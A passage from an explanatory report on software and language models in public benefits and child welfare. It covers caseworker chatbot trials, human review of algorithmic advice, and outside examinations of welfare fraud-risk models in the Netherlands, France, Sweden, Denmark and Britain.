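Nava, an American company, built a chatbot for caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules for *LLMs in social services* (2026), based on mistakes that government staff often make. For example, an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a legal disability cannot. The chatbot answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. On a subset of 89, it scored 85 percent with multiple choice but 76 percent when it wrote its own answers.

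Gosciak and colleagues then gave 45 of the questions to each of 125 caseworkers. Those who worked unaided got 49 percent right. The others saw a suggested answer to each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong. When 80 to 93 percent of the suggestions were correct, about as accurate as the real chatbot, these caseworkers got 73 percent right. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

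| Difficulty of question | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone. The caseworkers' estimates of the suggestions' accuracy had almost no relationship to the true figure. With or without suggestions, they did worse when the answer depended on a combination of facts about the client. People therefore also struggle with the sort of case that Alkhatib and Bernstein expected software to fail on.

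The trial probably overstates how much such a tool would help at work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, which they could normally do, and the suggestions appeared without anyone typing a question. According to Nava, a separate 14-week pilot tested the chatbot in everyday work with 61 caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline. It also reports an average accuracy gain of 40 percent. This seems to be a relative gain, since a rise from 49 percent to 70 percent, the average for all caseworkers who saw suggestions, is an increase of about two fifths.

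Government caseworkers may soon have something similar. GovExec (2026) reports that the nonprofit Code for America is developing the SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. The tool uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer caseworkers' questions about food stamps, drawing on federal regulations, state manuals and official directives.

Agencies could also use language models to write the rules for a rule engine. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in which models turned benefit policy into code. The models did better with detailed instructions and simple policies, and the report recommends that people check the results. This approach could make encoded rules easier to redesign, which would reduce the asymmetry that Dedyaev describes. But if nobody tests the code properly, agencies could end up with hundreds of incorrect rules, as Colorado did.

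Checking a whole file is harder than answering one question. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules each and flagged 11 of the 13 known departures from the bank's policy. It identified one of the other two but passed it because the application had already disclosed it. The model also found problems that the bank's staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and raised some false alarms. A false alarm in this setting takes up some of a loan officer's time, but in a benefits office a family could lose its income if the agency acted on one automatically.

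### Drafting questions in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues ran a more realistic test at Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When workers say they left a job for a good reason and the employer disagrees, an official writes questions to one or both sides. The researchers trained a small language model on past cases to suggest topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and then draft questions that the official could edit. Eight officials used it in some weeks and worked without it in others, producing 788 drafts for old claims. Reviewers from the office then compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

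The model made no measurable difference to quality overall and saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Officials who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 compared with 3.8, and all eight called it useful. If Colorado had relied only on their opinions, it might well have bought a tool with no proven benefit.

Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent in 54 percent of 90 comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without the model to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. Those officials may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog to clear. Workload may therefore explain much of the poor quality of the original questions. Two officials who said the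 model often gave them new ideas wrote better questions with it, but two are too few to show whom it would help.

Writing these questions is close to what Alkhatib and Bernstein meant by reflexivity, because it means noticing what is particular about a case before deciding it. Michigan's MiDAS sent people a standard questionnaire and treated certain answers as fraud. A system that asked each person about the actual discrepancy might have cleared many of them, even if the final decision still followed a fixed rule.

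### Reasoning without authority

A language model may work out that a $150 limit produces a silly result for a family with $151, but still refuse the family because its instructions require it to apply the limit. The model then has reflexivity without discretion. Some officials are in the same position. Idaho's hearing officers could listen to a good argument about someone's care budget, but had no power to change the budget.

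Other rules require interpretation, however strictly an agency tells its staff or software to follow them. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a participant in a study of food stamps asked whether a caseworker would treat money lent by a relative as a loan or as unearned income. The phrase "as a couple" also needs interpreting. A model that settles such a question exercises discretion even if it is not allowed to make exceptions, because the rule does not supply the answer. This remains true when an official signs off on whatever the model proposes. Austria's highest administrative court reasoned similarly about the scores shown to job advisers.

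An agency could go further and give a model explicit authority to make exceptions. Like an official, the model could then relax a rule for one family without the system being redesigned. But whoever trained or instructed the model would largely control how often it did so. DiSorbo and colleagues used explanations from 50 people to make GPT-4o far more lenient. An agency that did the same would change how the model treated every claimant, which is closer to amending a rule than to one official making an exception.

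Hayek's objection to discretion would apply fully here, because claimants could not know beforehand when the model would make an exception. If it behaved like the small models in St. Louis, it might also give the same family a different answer on a second run. Legislators could meet part of the objection by stating in the law which limits the model may relax and by how much. They could also reduce the benefit gradually as income rises, as happens with Rosa's supplement, so that a family $1 over an income limit would not need an exception.

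## What officials do with algorithmic advice

Agencies often answer objections to an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for instance, called its score a second opinion. Whether an official's review protects anyone depends on what officials do with the advice and how well they decide without it, since they can add mistakes as well as remove them.

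### Officials deciding alone

Lipsky inferred from case studies that overworked officials fall back on stereotypes. Researchers have since tested this by changing only a person's apparent ethnicity. In one American experiment, they emailed nearly 20,000 local public offices with routine questions, such as how to enrol a child in school. The offices answered 72 percent of the emails signed with typically white names and 68 percent of those signed with typically black names.

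In Florida, welfare case managers read invented cases and said whether they would recommend a sanction, a financial penalty for breaking the programme's rules. A discrediting detail in the file made them more likely to recommend a sanction for black and Latina clients, but not for white clients. State records showed the same pattern for black clients with an earlier sanction on file, while the results for Latinas were mixed. This matters for algorithms because a high risk score is also a discrediting detail.

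Officials also overlook people who need help. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that most children whom California first confirmed as victims of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have looked harmless, and no agency can visit every family. But the figure suggests that good predictions could help in many cases.

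### Deference and selective adherence

Citron blamed automation bias when Colorado officials approved wrong decisions. Officials may instead show what researchers call selective adherence, accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not. An official who suspects single mothers might accept a high fraud score for Rosa but look for an innocent explanation when the same software flags a married accountant.

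Researchers in the Netherlands ran three experiments to separate the two. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm group was not significantly more likely to follow the prediction than the expert group.

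The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. The researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suspected that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

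These experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so they don't show that people examine either's advice closely enough. In Gosciak and colleagues' trial, wrong suggestions misled many caseworkers even on easy questions, which suggests that people often don't. But those caseworkers had to rely on memory, while the Dutch participants had contrary evidence in front of them.

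In another experiment, 124 police officers did not follow an algorithm blindly either. Explanations of its advice did not affect their trust, but they trusted the advice more when it matched their professional judgement. If officials typically respond this way, a reviewer will tend to miss the algorithm's mistakes that she would have made herself.

Invented cases let researchers change one detail at a time, but participants' decisions don't affect any real teacher's job. Records from a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania show what officials did in real cases.

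### Allegheny's screening tool

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for the hotline workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses records of a family's contact with child welfare, the courts and other public services to estimate the chance that each child will be removed from home or reported again. It shows the worker the highest result for the family as a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although the worker can still decline it if a supervisor approves.

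The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had worked from faulty histories. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what workers do when software misstates the danger to a child, which nobody could ethically test on purpose.

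They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such reports. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

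Workers did not always follow the screen's advice. They investigated 66 percent of the reports it labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. When investigators visited the families with underestimated scores, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

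The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, so they may have reached a sensible decision without noticing that any score was wrong. The result for the child is the same whether or not they noticed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found less clear evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high, except in the top range. There is therefore stronger evidence that workers protected children whose risk the software had underrated than that they spared families a needless investigation. A needless investigation is the closer parallel to a false accusation of benefit fraud.

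### Race in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparities that the tool would have produced on its own. The county then told them that their data contained errors, including in children's identification numbers, and sent corrected records. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives their corrected figures for the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated.

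| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The corrected data left the main finding intact but reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0 percent of children, and workers using it were correct for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also doubted whether the comparison was fair, because it judged workers on how well they predicted the tool's target outcomes, which the workers were not trying to predict. An investigation can also affect whether a child is later removed.

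The hypothetical row assumes that the county would have investigated every child in the high-risk group, 58 percent of the total, which is more than the workers investigated. A county that automated the decision could choose another cut-off and get a different gap. To their credit, the workers seem to have declined to adopt the tool's larger disparity, but their own gap was almost the same before and after the tool arrived. None of these figures shows how much of any gap was discrimination, since reported families may differ in other ways.

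### The work of keeping a system going

Such records contain scores and decisions, but not the effort needed to make a system usable. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it to several algorithms. When the tools worked badly, decisions became inconsistent and the agency's procedures broke down. The caseworkers had to repair the damage themselves, on top of their usual work and under pressure from the organisation.

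This resembled the workarounds of Colorado's benefits staff. An evaluation based only on final decisions could credit the software for corrections the caseworkers made. The agency also had a simpler tool that led to better outcomes, but creating the conditions to use it properly required a large investment. Other researchers can use fieldwork at one agency to identify what their data leave out, though not to estimate how common these problems are.

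Danish caseworkers described another use for algorithmic advice. Researchers held a workshop with 35 of them from various public services, then interviewed five who specialised in finding placements for unemployed people. The caseworkers thought AI would be valuable if it supported their arguments, for example when they wanted to persuade a manager to spend more on someone or justify a particular programme to the unemployed person. Using a score this way may help a client get more support, but the caseworker has already made up her mind and is not checking whether the score is right.

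### Overrides as a scarce budget

An official who spots mistakes in the algorithm's advice may be unable to correct them all. Her supervisor may tolerate only so many departures from the recommendation, and she can't move a family into better housing if none is available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) therefore treats overrides as a budget that a caseworker has to make last.

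At each decision in their model, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. The caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more, but only a fixed number of times. Her best strategy is to override when the gain is larger than the value of saving the override for later.

Suppose an official has two decisions left, can override the default only once, and measures success in extra months of stable housing. The default has an even chance of being right at the second decision. If it is wrong, an override will gain six months on average. Saving the override therefore gains three months on average, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least that much. If she had more overrides left, she could use one for a smaller gain.

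Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, how often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed across cases, not on their overall size. Doubling every gain would also double the value of saving an override, so her best choice would stay the same. If a few cases offer enormous gains, such as getting someone out of immediate danger, she should wait for one. If the gains are fairly similar, waiting achieves little and she should use her overrides early.

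They compared this with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a formula, so the researchers reconstructed a default from the caseworkers' usual practice, using 34 facts about each household, and counted any placement that departed from it as an override.

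The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 percent lower at weekends. They were 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. Caseworkers were also less likely to override a default of transitional housing and send a household to a shelter when more transitional housing had become vacant. The odds fell by roughly a fifth when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week.

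The calendar pattern is consistent with caseworkers using their overrides early, but it could also arise because fewer staff work at weekends or because difficult cases wait until Monday. Pokharel and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations and treat the timing results as descriptive. Because the default was the caseworkers' own habit, the data also can't show how they would have responded to a computer's advice. Still, whether a household got unusual treatment, good or bad, appears to have depended partly on which week it asked for help.

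### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

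Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Officials with real discretion may use it badly. American judges who received risk scores frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

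Policies that ask for meaningful oversight generally expect officials to understand the software and weigh all the evidence. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. Agencies adopt software because they think it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction.

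More seriously, he argues that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But that doesn't show that the score makes no difference to other defendants, and judges have a reason to consult it only if it sometimes changes a sentence.

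Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but their superiors had decided to use the system.

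Green wants the software to be supervised. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and get public approval before starting. The justification would have to include evidence that the reviewers can do what the agency expects of them.

### A trial with real families

The best evidence against Green's claim that reviewers don't help comes from child welfare. He acknowledged the Allegheny findings but thought most research supported his claim. Grimon and Mills have since reported a much stronger test, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

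Teams of about five child protection workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore it. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

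Afterwards, the children in this group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. That difference was borderline and could be due to chance. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect also improved, and that change was just statistically significant. The teams investigated no more families than before, so they seem to have become better at choosing which ones to investigate.

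The teams did not investigate children with high scores more often. The teams' notes contained more references to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation, which the model did not use. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

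Following the score strictly would probably not have worked better. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the software, teams using the tool did at least as well as this rule across all realistic estimates of an investigation's benefit, though the difference was within the margin of error. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. Teams without the score investigated black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. The gap seems to have narrowed when teams had the score, but only 170 of the children were black.

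One of the tool's developers helped to lead the research programme that included the trial, so a repeat by a more independent team would be useful. The hospital records reduce this concern because they came from outside the child protection agency and the developers had not used them to build the model.

### When a reviewer can help

The Colorado trial shows that advice can improve officials' decisions, but Allegheny's faulty scores are better evidence on whether officials catch bad advice. In both counties, workers had information that the model lacked and the authority to disagree with it. Colorado's teams had also practised on examples in which the score was a poor guide, such as a child with no history of contact with the agency but a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

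Reviewers in many of the systems that harmed people, such as those in Michigan, Idaho and the Netherlands, had fewer of these advantages. Green's criticism seems right here, because more attentive staff would not have made up for a bad rule or a lack of authority.

The advantages can also disappear over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would be as good at it. One precaution is to make officials record a provisional decision before they see the advice, which Green notes has improved decisions in experiments. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend similar measures, arguing that officials who defer to software in serious cases neglect a moral duty to use their own judgement. These measures take time, which an agency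 that adopted software to clear its backlog may be reluctant to give its staff.

Agencies can test what works, as Green would require. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. For some analysts, an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases, and the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Separately, the researchers gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised that share by about 4 points. If the agency had introduced both changes everywhere at once, it would have seen almost no difference and might have concluded that neither mattered.

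## Fraud-risk models examined by outsiders, from 2021

An official who can overrule a risk score needs to know how often the score is wrong, and about whom. Many agencies have refused to disclose this, as the Dutch government did with SyRI. Since 2021, journalists and campaigners have obtained some of the models that produce these scores, or the agencies' own tests of them.

### How a risk model learns from past investigations

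An agency trains a risk model on the results of past investigations, then uses it to score current claimants and investigates those with the highest scores. The city of Rotterdam's model, for example, consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. Each new tree partly corrected the errors of the ones before it, and the model combined the numbers from all 500 into a score between 0 and 1.

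A model trained on past investigations can be biased even if no official is prejudiced, because the people an agency has investigated are rarely typical. Suppose men and women make mistakes in their claims equally often, but officials investigate women mostly after tip-offs and men mostly by checking whole neighbourhoods. They find mistakes in 30 percent of the women's cases and 5 percent of the men's. In the training data, women look six times as likely as men to have an incorrect claim, so the model gives them higher scores. Officials may then investigate more women and so find more of their mistakes, which is the circle that Lipsky described in policing.

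An agency can guard against this by also investigating people at random, which shows how common mistakes are in each group. But it has to keep those results separate, or give them enough weight, when training and testing the model.

### Why equal accuracy can still be unfair

As the example of Rosa's supplement showed, most of the people a model flags may be innocent. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, 2 percent of them incorrect, and its model flags 70 percent of the incorrect claims and 10 percent of the correct ones. Of the 11,200 people it flags, 9,800 have done nothing wrong. Only 12.5 percent of the flags are right, though that is more than six times the 2 percent expected from choosing people at random. The number of innocent people flagged can also differ between groups.

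The 9,800 may not be spread evenly. In the table, half the claimants are tenants and half are homeowners. Tenants make more mistakes, perhaps because they move more often and have more changes to report.

| | Tenants | Homeowners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 1,050 | 350 | 1,400 |
| Correct claims flagged | 7,350 | 2,450 | 9,800 |
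| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 15.2% | 4.9% | 10% |

A tenant with a correct claim is three times as likely to be investigated as a homeowner with a correct claim. The agency could still truthfully say that its model is equally accurate for both groups, because it catches 70 percent of the incorrect claims in each and its flags are right equally often.

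A different model could flag 10 percent of correct claims and 70 percent of incorrect ones in both groups. About 18 percent of its flags on tenants would then be right, compared with 7 percent of those on homeowners, so homeowners could complain that the agency was investigating them on weaker grounds. As long as tenants make more mistakes, no imperfect model can give both groups equal results on all these measures, and the agency has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

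### Rotterdam

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city ranked them by risk of fraud, using a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

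Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism organisation, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries to find a model it could test, but only Rotterdam provided one. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising it instead. However, the city had accidentally included the data itself, without names, in the file containing the charts.

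The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, languages, roommates, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. According to PS News (2023), the city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations.

Braun and colleagues tested the effect of each characteristic by changing it in copies of the data. For sex, they recorded everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, then ran both through the model. Nothing else differed, so any change in the scores came from sex alone. They counted people as high risk if they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data. By this test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

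The researchers also compared the real people in the data, which sometimes gave different results. Parents were over-represented among high-risk people by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share.

Small effects added up when the outside examiners changed several facts about each person together. When they changed everyone in the data to a migrant mother, more than 26 percent scored as high risk, over five times as many as when they changed everyone to a single Dutch man.

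Age had by far the largest influence on the risk scores, and young people scored highest. The model was also least reliable for young people, because its training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The model was not very accurate overall either. In Rotterdam's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. When the city selected people at random, it found a breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases. If the two figures are comparable, roughly two thirds of the people the model selected had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly harsh, but the gain was small for a system that sent investigators to people's homes partly because of their age and language.

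Braun and colleagues did not have the results of the past investigations, so they could not check whether people with higher scores broke the rules more often. Someone who reads Dutch poorly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms, but a translated form would probably prevent more of those mistakes than a fraud investigation would. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

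The city accepted the findings about bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors also criticised the model that year because some of its data could lead to biased results and because people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The model's code included a script to check whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

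### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job staff did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The model used only 15 facts, none of them sex or ethnic background, and its designers chose a technique that shows how each fact affects the score.

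Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists its documents and code as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, but the figures largely matched its internal reports.

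The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without any consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure of fairness.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
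| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on three of these measures and against Dutch people on the fourth. As with the tenants and homeowners, the measures disagree because the groups differed to begin with. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. That difference may be unreliable, since the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective.

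The city chose the third measure, because needless investigations are stressful and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. On this measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared nearly twice as badly as Western ones. The city therefore retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had done nothing wrong and less to those in which they had. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared, but full-time parents fared even worse. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people.

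In the summer of 2023 the city used the retrained model on all new applications, this time with real investigations. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction: it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city also investigated more people than before, and its investigations were barely more likely to find a problem.

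Investigations probably rose because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while staff had normally flagged about 7 percent of recipients. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may have been too few to measure differences between groups precisely, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

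The city announced in November 2023 that it was stopping the project. Lighthouse Reports attributes the decision to the pilot's results. According to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on the chosen measures, but the city council ended it over concerns shared by the Participatieraad, an advisory council that represented the people affected. The published figures fit Lighthouse Reports' account better, but councillors could have objected to the project even if the figures had been good. Some of the advisory council's objections concerned the use of personal data, which retraining the model would not have resolved.

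Stopping the model did not make the process fair. The city's earlier tests had found that its staff wrongly investigated women more often than men. During the pilot the model replaced the staff's screening completely, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

### France, Sweden and Denmark

National agencies elsewhere have let outsiders see less. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for old versions of the model that the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to give households a risk score. It reported in 2023 that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

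Sweden's social insurance agency would not explain how its model worked, saying this would help people evade it. But the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners obtained data on parents the model had flagged when they claimed benefit for looking after a sick child. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

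In Denmark, Amnesty International received redacted descriptions of some models but not the data to test them. It reported in 2024 that one model was used to find people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, and another to find unusual living arrangements that might indicate a hidden partner. The benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, refused a joint audit and denied using social scoring.

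Descriptions like these can reveal an objectionable factor, but not how many innocent people it affects. Outsiders could use the Swedish data to see who was affected, but not to identify the factors responsible. Rotterdam's release was valuable because it included both the model and its training data.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. In 2020 auditors reported about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced a model in 2021 to score each request for fraud risk. An employee reviews requests with high scores and decides whether to pay.

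A minister told Parliament that checks for bias in the department's models had "not identified any areas of concern", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

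DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives a fuller analysis, covering the year to March 2025. The table compares each group with the one in brackets, so a figure of 2 would mean twice as likely. The department counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance.

| | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was right |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
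| Aged 55 to 65 (aged 35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples (single people) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness (people not reporting one) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Foreign applicants were in much the same position as the tenants in the earlier example. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were right about as often for both groups, so the share of foreign applicants it referred wrongly was also more than twice as high. It also referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often, and those referrals were right less often.

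The department accepted that the results for foreigners and older people needed attention and promised to retrain the model. But it called the results for couples and people with an illness good, because both figures in each row were below 1. This test was lenient, since referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, a worse result than the one for older people.

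The figures for illness also show why a "disparity" in a headline needs checking. In this analysis, the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others. The department could not test for differences by race or sex at all, because fewer than 70 percent of the people referred had answered its optional questions about them. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

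The process has some good safeguards. Employees also receive randomly chosen requests, and nobody tells them which ones the model referred, so they cannot simply defer to a high score. People whose requests they approve typically wait one extra day. If an employee wrongly refuses a request, the applicant may suffer much more, but the department would count that refusal as a success for the model in its figures.

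The benefits seem modest. The department says the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud. But Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It would not tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost. Schofield attributed much larger savings to the department's controls as a whole, and some fraudsters may have stopped applying because of the checks.

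In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. Its report *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information had satisfied it that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. A model that leaves out nationality can still be biased, as Amsterdam found, because it may use other facts that are related to nationality. The IMA may have seen evidence that settles this, but outsiders cannot check, because the department's public figures do not separate EU citizens from other foreigners and its official description of the model leaves out details in 17 places.

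The department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026. In September, the committee published the accompanying letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

### A new model for choosing whose claim to review

The department also reviews existing Universal Credit claims under a scheme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff ask claimants for documents and check their claims for mistakes. The scheme began in 2022 and had covered more than a million claims by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The department wants it to save £13.6 billion by 2030. In 2024–25 staff found something wrong with 20 percent of the claims they reviewed, fewer than expected (National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025)). About four in five of the people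 reviewed therefore had correct claims.

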